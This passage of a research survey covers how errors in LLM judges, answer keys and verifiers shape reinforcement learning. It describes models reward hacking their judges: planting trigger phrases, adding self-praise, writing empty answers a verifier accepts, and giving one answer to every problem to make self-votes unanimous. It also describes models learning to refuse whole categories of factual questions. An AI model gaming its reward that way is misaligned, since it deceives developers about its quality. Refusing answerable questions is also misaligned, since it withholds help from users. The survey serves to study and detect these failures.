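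The starting frequency matters because a trigger phrase takes over only if it spreads before the model learns to add correctly. In this experiment a right answer always earns 1, so a wrong answer with the phrase can earn as much but never more. Once every answer contains the phrase, the rewards no longer favour correct sums. The phrase in the earlier theoretical example could take over from a much lower starting frequency because that judge also rejected 10% of right answers, which gave the phrase a permanent advantage. None of the 51 phrases started below 5%, so these runs do not test how a real model responds to a very rare trigger.

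The results with unreliable triggers fit this explanation. When the judge accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, those answers received a lower average reward than correct ones. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, but began to recover after about 100 steps. When the judge accepted them only half the time, the model never exploited the error and trained almost normally.

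The effect of a planted error also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot, never wrote "python" in its answers to these sums, so the planted error had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most of the tolerances for near misses, which had caused only plateaus in the other two models. Egashira and colleagues think it collapsed because it was already good at getting close to the right answer.

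Two errors in the same judge can also interact. The researchers combined the "Certainly" error with the rejection of English and gave 0 to answers that triggered both. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. Olmo collapsed completely with the same judge.

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of a perfect verifier could repair the damage. Using it at one step in every ten turned the plateaus into delays. The "python" run still collapsed on that schedule, and preventing the collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger, combining the phrase with correct reasoning that both judges accepted. Occasional checks by an expensive, reliable judge can therefore protect accuracy without removing a habit learned from the cheap one.

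The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse also appeared in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. However, all of this evidence comes from one narrow task with simple, artificial errors, and the mistakes of real judges can rarely be reduced to a single word.

### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a judge of open-ended answers. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two copies of an LLM judge. One grades each answer against a rubric, and the other looks only for a chosen feature. The reward is

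$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. The researchers treat the rubric score as the true reward. It comes from a language model and has errors of its own, but it does show whether quality falls as the planted feature spreads.

Wang and colleagues planted four biases in the judge, one at a time: for particular words, for kind wishes to the reader, for answers that praise themselves, and for a fixed three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with each biased judge on two datasets, VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. They date the start of hacking to the step when the gap between the reward and the rubric score has become large and many of the top-scoring answers show the feature the judge favors.

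| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Points lost on a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Kind wishes | 68 | 1.02 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 11.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 9.6 |

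The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers had the feature in the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each dataset, the model found a bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher.

The likely explanation is the covariance described in the previous section, since both the reward for quality and the bonus reinforce a feature that appears in good answers. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from six runs of a single model, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.

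In CHERRL, self-praise was more common in bad answers, yet the model eventually exploited it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, similar phrases disappeared if they were rare enough, because a right answer already earned the maximum. In CHERRL, a good answer earns another 0.5 by praising itself, so self-praise raises the score however good the answers become. A judge that adds points for a feature is therefore more dangerous over a long training run than one that ignores mistakes when the feature is present.

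Self-praise appeared last on both datasets but lowered benchmark scores the most. The losses in the table are relative to a model trained without the bias. On HealthBench, the self-praising model also scored lower than it had before training (36.1, down from 42.8). A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed this bias on both datasets.

The model never exploited the bias towards kind wishes on VerInstruct or the one towards three-part answers on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in answers to those questions for training to find them in the time available. The three-part structure also spread slowly on VerInstruct after its onset. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to write in this structure, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. So a bias that a small model barely uses could be easier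 for a more capable one to exploit.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could spot the hacking from training logs that left out the separate rubric scores. The model compared answers from early and late in training and looked for habits that had become more common. It detected all six cases and estimated when each began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that looked at sampled steps one at a time missed three.

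### Wrong answers in the key

In the experiments on random flips, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the answers the model tends to give. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied the opposite case, an answer key filled with the model's own mistakes. Such keys can arise in practice when developers use a language model to write the reference answers.

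The key came from an earlier study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, who had collected wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained the same model to reproduce them. They reported accuracy within 5% of that achieved by training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Sometimes the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and sometimes the checking software failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang then used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to help find and remove the right answers, which made up 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

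The model trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers was 9 points less accurate than one trained on correct keys on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, and 8.5 to 10 points less accurate on other mathematics tests. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box, right or wrong. When Zhu and Kang mixed right and wrong keys, average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, with a drop of 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points at 100%.

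A wrong key causes both kinds of error, because it rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer that the model already tends to give. J is therefore negative on that question, and each update makes the mistake more likely. The average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, because repeating its own mistakes is easier for a model than learning something new. The model's answers also became shorter and less varied. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training.

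Zhu and Kang applied Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which adjusts for known error rates, using the true share of wrong answer keys. Accuracy was about the same as with no correction. The correction assumes that errors are random, but wrong keys reject every right answer to some questions and none to others.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and, separately, on a corrected version. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate.

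The two studies planted different errors, which is why their title only seems to contradict that of Plesner and colleagues. Suppose that 10% of verdicts are wrong. If the judge reverses a random tenth of groups and chooses new ones each time, as in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, every question gets correct verdicts nine times out of ten. J is then 0.8 on all questions, and the mistakes average out with more training. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, J is 1 on most questions and negative on the rest. It stays negative however often those questions come up, so more training reinforces the wrong answers.

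Wrong keys do not always do more harm than reversed groups. When half the groups are reversed at random, J is zero on every question, and Plesner and colleagues' model ended up worse than it started. When half the keys are wrong, the model can still learn from the correct half, and Zhu and Kang's model ended 3 to 7 points behind one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang found no harmless share of wrong keys, but the word "destructive" in their title is strong for a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys are wrong.

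Gupta and Joshi resolve the contradiction in the same way, and conclude more broadly from their 58 studies that the kind of error determines whether training slows down, stalls or collapses, while the error rate determines how much is lost within each of these outcomes. Random errors mostly slow learning, and errors that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors that depend on the question and that the model cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or by a limited amount. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects, not their size, because the studies differ too much in models and training budgets.

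### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Lv and colleagues obtained a similar result by rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answer. The model scored more than 70%, close to the 75% it scored with correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so in theory accuracy should only drift.

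One explanation is that GRPO, the training method, usually *clips* its updates. It stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far, for example by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 5% reaches this limit at 6%, but a token at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well for it on mathematics, so strengthening this habit could raise its accuracy.

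A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 paper, argues that such gains reflect contaminated data and notes that they do not carry over to Llama or OLMo models. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

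Others think the effect depends on how good the model already is at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that models already strong at some logic tasks also improved on them under random rewards, and concludes that contamination alone can't explain the effect. Another group calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and found gains in models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

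All three explanations assume that the model had the ability before training and that the reward only brought it out. That assumption may also explain a result that seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang's. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems even when nearly all the keys were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. Zhu and Kang's Qwen model also improved slightly on its starting accuracy when it had one attempt per problem. The 9-point loss they found is relative to training on correct keys, so both results can be true.

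An improvement over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a judge's errors are harmless. It is better to compare the trained model with one trained on correct verdicts and one rewarded only for the format of its answers. The choice of model also matters, because almost any reward can appear to work on older mathematics benchmarks when the model is from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

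## A judge's doubts about one kind of question

Most of the lasting errors described so far were tied to something in the answer, such as a word or a format. An error can also be tied to the subject of the question. Yue and Vance studied both kinds of error in 814 training runs, in which two models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The models memorised wrong verdicts on single answers but rarely carried them over to new questions. But when a judge rejected most correct answers to one kind of question, the models learned to refuse that whole kind of question.

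### Answer or "I don't know"

The trained models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run trained a model on 750 questions from one of three public sets (PopQA, TriviaQA and NQ-open) and tested it on about 750 others. An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore scores higher on average only when the model is right more than half the time. Training lasted 120 steps with a drift penalty, and each question came up about five times.

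The judges differed in the information they received. One was an answer key, which checks the answer for an accepted string. Five open LLM judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters received only the question and the answer, and gave a probability that the answer was right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, also graded without a reference. In some runs, one of the open judges, Qwen3.5-9B, received the reference answer too. Yue and Vance also built judges whose errors they placed by hand.

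An LLM judge needs a threshold to turn its probability into a verdict, and the usual threshold of 0.5 is too lenient for this task. At that threshold, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted a third to a half of the models' wrong answers on PopQA, and the models learned to answer nearly everything. Llama then gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. The results changed little when the judge was told to accept only answers it was certain of. When the reward for "I don't know" was raised to 0.85, Qwen still gave twice as many wrong answers as it did when trained with the answer key, because the judge kept rewarding them.

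The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50% of the untrained model's answers or, in the strict setting, 35%. This has an unavoidable cost. If a judge accepts a share $A$ of the answers and a share $\rho$ of them is right, it must reject at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones. Before training, 83% of Llama's answers on PopQA were right, so a judge that accepts 35% of them has to reject at least 58% of the right answers, however much it knows. Judges differ in which right answers they reject.

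### Verdicts on single answers

A judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. For a cleaner test, Yue and Vance made a judge that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, picked by a scrambling rule that no model could work out. After training, this judge accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance. The model memorised more when a question came up more often, and extra training steps added almost nothing beyond that.

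Models also learn little from correct verdicts. Yue and Vance measured what a model learns from a judge that knows the answers by comparing it with the untrained model following a simple rule. The untrained model wrote 32 answers to each question and said "I don't know" as often as the trained model did, on the questions where its answers agreed least. A right answer scored 100, "I don't know" 50 and a wrong answer 0. Models trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but both gains could be chance.

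Training does change a few answers. With these three judges, 1.5 to 2.0 answers in a hundred went from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 went from right to wrong. Some of these changes also occurred when a model trained on its own majority answers, without outside knowledge. After subtracting those, Yue and Vance estimate that the judge's knowledge corrects about one answer per hundred new questions. They explain that a reward can only favor answers the model already gives, and on a new question no judge is there to pick one. Training is still useful, because the model can now do in one attempt what used to take 32 answers and a vote.

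### The capitals of former states

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but Qwen3.5-9B in the strict setting rejected 11 of those answers. The judge had rated such answers as probably right. For example, it gave "Rome" for the Roman Republic a probability of 0.96, just below the threshold of 0.98.

Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states. Before training, Llama answered 187 of them correctly. After training, it refused 98% of those 187, including the capitals of the Roman Empire, Austria-Hungary and Yugoslavia. It refused only 1% of the capitals of 65 present-day countries. With three other judges in the strict setting, Llama refused 89% to 94% of the former-state capitals it had answered correctly before training. Qwen refused 53% to 82% with the four judges.

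Strictness alone accounts for part of this. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until the models refused equally often overall, Llama lost 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen lost 19%.

The judge had mainly changed how often Llama answered questions about capitals, not whether it could answer them correctly. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and its variants, the model named the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

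### Changing twelve verdicts

To test whether those few training answers caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections onto the training questions and set the verdicts on the twelve right answers by hand. All other verdicts stayed almost identical. The table shows how many known former-state capitals the models then refused.

| Right training answers rejected | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
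| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections ended at 9% and 54%, so the first row is uncertain. But every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than any run with none rejected.

The effect does not require a strict judge. Yue and Vance repeated the test at a milder threshold, where the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Llama refused 5% of the known former-state capitals when the judge accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. In both cases it refused less than a tenth of ordinary new questions. With live judges at the same threshold, Llama refused 42% and 38% of these capitals under two judges, and 3% and 7% under two others.

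Which questions a model stops answering also depends on the judge's verdicts on similar questions. One set of judges rejected answers to whole types of question, but none about capitals. Models trained on their verdicts refused about two thirds of all new questions, but at most 2% of those about capitals of former states. Another judge rejected about as many answers in total but spread its rejections across capitals of every kind, and Llama then also stopped answering 60% of the questions about present-day capitals. A model stops answering one category alone only when the judge rejects answers in that category and accepts answers to similar questions.

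Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for why shared errors spread. Each update to a model sums contributions from many questions, and they found that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Errors that follow a common rule push the parameters in the same direction and add up, while errors specific to one question push in unrelated directions and largely cancel.

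They tested this on a small Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems by measuring the cosine between the expected update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Reversing a random 20% of verdicts left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule, so that the judge rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones, lowered it to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of verdicts, the expected update pointed slightly away from the correct one. These are calculations for a single update. Wilson and colleagues expect errors on single questions to accumulate when the same questions keep coming up, which fits the memorising that Yue and Vance observed.

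### Beyond the judge's own error rate

A trained model can also distinguish between kinds of question more sharply than its judge does. In the strict setting, an OLMo judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right, but only 46% of the present-day ones. The Llama model trained with that judge refused 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones.

With all four judges, Llama refused to name the capitals of former states more often than the judge rejected the correct answers. The clearest case was a Gemma judge that rejected 63% of the correct answers. After training with that judge, Llama refused 91% of the questions, compared with 2% after training on the answer key. The judges' errors about present-day capitals mostly disappeared in training. Qwen usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected, but it still refused 31% to 58% of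 the ones its judge would have accepted.

The usual measurements would not show this loss. Across all new questions, the models trained with strict judges refused to give 25.5 of every 100 answers they knew, about the same as the 26.6 for models trained with random rejections. The strict judges had shifted refusals from some kinds of question to others without increasing the total.

A jury of five judges did not prevent the loss, because judges tend to reject the same right answers. When its majority verdict was set to accept 35% of answers, the jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. Qwen then refused 85% of the questions about capitals, and Llama refused 95%. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with it.

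### Other categories, answer keys and style

Llama and Qwen also began refusing many questions of a second kind, "In what country is X?". Yue and Vance suspected this from the judges' rejections and a handful of test questions, then checked it on 2,569 new ones. After training on the judges' verdicts, Llama refused 83% of the country questions it had answered confidently and correctly before training. It refused 42% after training with random rejections at the same rate, and 3% after training on the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%.

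An answer key can do similar damage. The key for NQ-open lists few accepted wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate check counted as right. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, so the models learned to refuse in general. Llama refused 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than before training. Qwen refused every question in four of six runs. In those runs it had also lost knowledge, since it was right on only 4% of questions when forced to answer, down from 26%.

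The form of an answer carries over easily because a model can use it for any question. In all eight runs, models trained with a judge that accepted long wrong answers gave longer answers to new questions. A change in form can even help, as when Llama trained with the OLMo judge answered NQ-open in full sentences and correctly answered about a third of the questions it used to get wrong. But a small Granite model trained without the drift penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

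Yue and Vance put these errors on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

| Error in the judge | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers by a rule that no model can see | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects right answers, as a strict LLM judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
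| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

These results all come from short factual answers, and each is based on only two to six runs. Three smaller models showed the same pattern, but blind spots carried over more weakly. The finding that knowledge survives also depends on the drift penalty. Without it, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

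The researchers tried to extend the study to safety refusals, but the results were inconclusive. Two untrained models answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate in any category, so there was no blind spot to pass on, and the researchers trained no models on the task. It is still unknown whether a safety judge could teach a model to refuse a whole harmless subject.

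### Counting rejections by kind of question

Yue and Vance propose an audit to find such blind spots before training. The developer has the untrained model answer each training question 32 times and keeps the answers that at least 31 of the samples agree on. The judge then scores these answers at the threshold planned for training, and the developer counts its rejections for each kind of question. The model will probably give up any kind that the judge mostly rejects.

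This needs no answer key because about nine in ten of the kept answers are right. In the strict setting, the judges rejected 75% of the kept answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% of all kept answers.

The count predicts losses well only when the judge is strict. For Llama, the researchers ranked ten kinds of question by rejections before training and by refusals afterwards. The correlation between the rankings was 0.65 in the strict setting, 0.50 when the judge accepted half the answers, and only 0.14 at the milder threshold, which a developer is more likely to choose. The count also barely predicted how much of a loss came from the judge's particular errors rather than from strictness alone.

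The choice of categories also matters. Of the ten kinds of question, the judges rejected those about capitals least often, because most concerned familiar countries. A developer who put all capitals in one category would have seen a rejection rate of 18% and missed the problem with former states. Yue and Vance therefore also recommend breaking down refusals by kind of question after training.

### The model's own vote as the judge

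Because so little of a judge's knowledge carries over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a judge with no knowledge of its own. Before training, the model answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, that answer becomes the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. The table compares the results on PopQA, using the same 0–100 scale as before.

| Judge | Score, Qwen | Score, Llama | Known former-state capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) |
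|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0%, 2% |
| Sonnet | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0%, 0% |
| Model's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9%, 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82%, 98% |

On average over both models and all three question sets, the vote scored 0.2 points below the answer key, which could be chance. Sonnet scored 2.0 points above the vote, so a knowledgeable judge still has some value.

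The vote fails when a model is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time, and the model trained on them scored 3.4 points below one trained on the answer key. Requiring 27 votes fixed this. But finding the right threshold requires labelled questions, and with 100 of them the estimate for this case could be anywhere from 15 to 31 votes.

Longer training is a bigger worry. In similar methods for mathematics, the vote is usually live, meaning that the most common answer in each new group becomes the answer key for that group. This works at first even when many majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers usually differ from one another, so few match a wrong majority answer, and the rest correctly receive a reward of 0.

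That protection disappears as the answers converge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on live votes. At first its accuracy kept pace with that of a model trained on an answer key. On the hardest problem set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which made every vote unanimous.

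Other researchers saw the same thing. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a small Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics problem, and both answers earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes another model that reasoned correctly and then answered 0.

Careful tuning delays the collapse but does not seem to prevent it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. In 600-step runs, a small Qwen model stayed stable with 128 or fewer training questions and collapsed with 512 or more.

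Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to the parameters that all questions share. A slight drift towards one answer affects every question, and each question's vote reinforces it, so the drift grows faster with more questions. In a small model, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse. But small training sets are not always safe. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that trained on competition problems where almost every majority answer was wrong. The model's answers became nearly unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero.

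Yue and Vance used 750 questions, enough to cause a collapse in the experiments by He and colleagues, but they trained for only 120 steps. They also froze the vote by taking it once, before training, so the model could not make the vote agree with it by answering 0 to everything. Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen votes kept training stable and gave similar accuracy to live ones. But frozen votes can't improve with the model. Wilson and colleagues calculated that after 20 steps, frozen votes gave only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for live votes. The frozen vote is therefore the safer choice, but Yue and Vance's runs are too short to show how well it works in long training.

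A developer can use a few labelled questions to decide when to stop training. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, holding out 1% of the problems was enough to find when performance peaked. But average accuracy can hide losses here too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of live votes in which three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and learned only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

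## Training against judges with errors of their own

The judges that developers use in practice make errors that nobody introduced on purpose, so researchers need a second, more reliable judge to find them. The second judge is usually a larger language model that also makes errors, which limits how much these experiments can prove.

### Right answers that checkers reject

The simplest verifiers use fixed rules to compare a final answer with the answer key, and reject many right answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in a large mathematics collection four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two language models then regraded these and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found only one mistake.

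That figure is a share of the rejections, not of all right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the false-negative rate and found that common rule-based checkers reject 14% of right answers on average. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right.

When a checker rejects a right answer, the cause is usually a difference in wording, formatting or notation. For example, the answer key may say "3 hours" where the model says "180 minutes". Huang and colleagues found that checkers reject more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with less standard answers. On a set of general science questions, one checker recognised only 47% of right answers.

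In theory, a model can avoid false negatives by changing its answer format, as the models trained on arithmetic did. This didn't happen when Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with Prime Verifier. The checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers throughout training, probably because the form it accepts differs from question to question. Early in training, it found no right answer to 50% of the questions, while the language models judging the same answers found none for only 35%. The other 15% of questions were wasted, because every answer scored 0 even though some were right.

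To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that regrades only what the checker rejects. It added about 6% overhead to training.

| Trained model | Test | Checker alone | Checker with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers that are hard to check | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three standard tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answers that are hard to check | 62.7% | 69.1% |
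| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of three standard tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain is on questions whose answers are hard to check. The standard tests may understate the improvement, because Xu and colleagues graded them with Prime Verifier. But they trained on questions where the checker was known to fail, so the benefit on an ordinary training set would probably be smaller. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

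### More accurate on a fixed test, worse in training

Huang and colleagues also had a small language model regrade the answers that the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, and longer training did not close the gap.

They next fine-tuned the small verifier to try to improve it. On a fixed test of answers that the rules had rejected, the verifier recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

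The fine-tuned verifier was the better judge by both measures, but it failed when used to train a model. After about 450 steps, the reward from the verifier jumped while the reward that GPT-4o would have given fell, and the model's accuracy then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The model's best score before the collapse, 55.6%, was barely above the result with the rules alone.

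The fixed test contained only ordinary attempts at the problems, so it did not reveal this weakness. Huang and colleagues built a second test with 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer. Fine-tuning had raised the verifier's error rate on one kind from 22% to 35%. But the original verifier also accepted more than 20% of the answers of several kinds, and the model trained with it never exploited those errors. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak to find them. Anyone choosing a verifier by the second test would therefore have rejected both versions, even though the original worked, at least with this model.

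xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing any reasoning, was the most robust verifier in the second test. In training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy did not collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that a bad answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, and that xVerify is less vulnerable because it skips that step.

### How AI feedback and rubrics become a reward

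Essays and medical advice have no answer key for a verifier to check against, so developers use AI feedback. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two common forms. In the first, the judge reads a request and one answer and gives a score from 0 to 9. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4.

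In the second form, the judge compares the answers in a group two at a time, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and training this way took about six times as long.

A rubric divides the judgement into smaller ones. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

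$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about ibuprofen gives 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose and 3 for warning people with stomach ulcers. Recommending aspirin alongside ibuprofen has a weight of −2, so an answer earns 2 points for not doing so. An answer that gives the dose, mentions that the drug can upset the stomach and says nothing about aspirin should score (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A judge that counts the remark about upset stomachs as the ulcer warning gives it 1.0.

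*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an answer key is a special case of a rubric, with the single criterion that the answer matches the key. Developers can also use both in the same training run. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

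### Criteria credited by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's improvement under a rubric judge is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three models on a panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected it.

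| Judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the share of new credits that were wrong under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than the level of that share. A judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will keep producing new credits, many of them wrong, even if the model learns nothing. But inconsistency alone does not explain why the wrong share grew by 26 percentage points in medicine.

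The audit before training understated the difference between the judges. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B on the untrained model's answers, but about seven times as many during training. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

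On the separate HealthBench questions, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they didn't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that took fewer resources than the panel. They had the model answer with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how probable the model found the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

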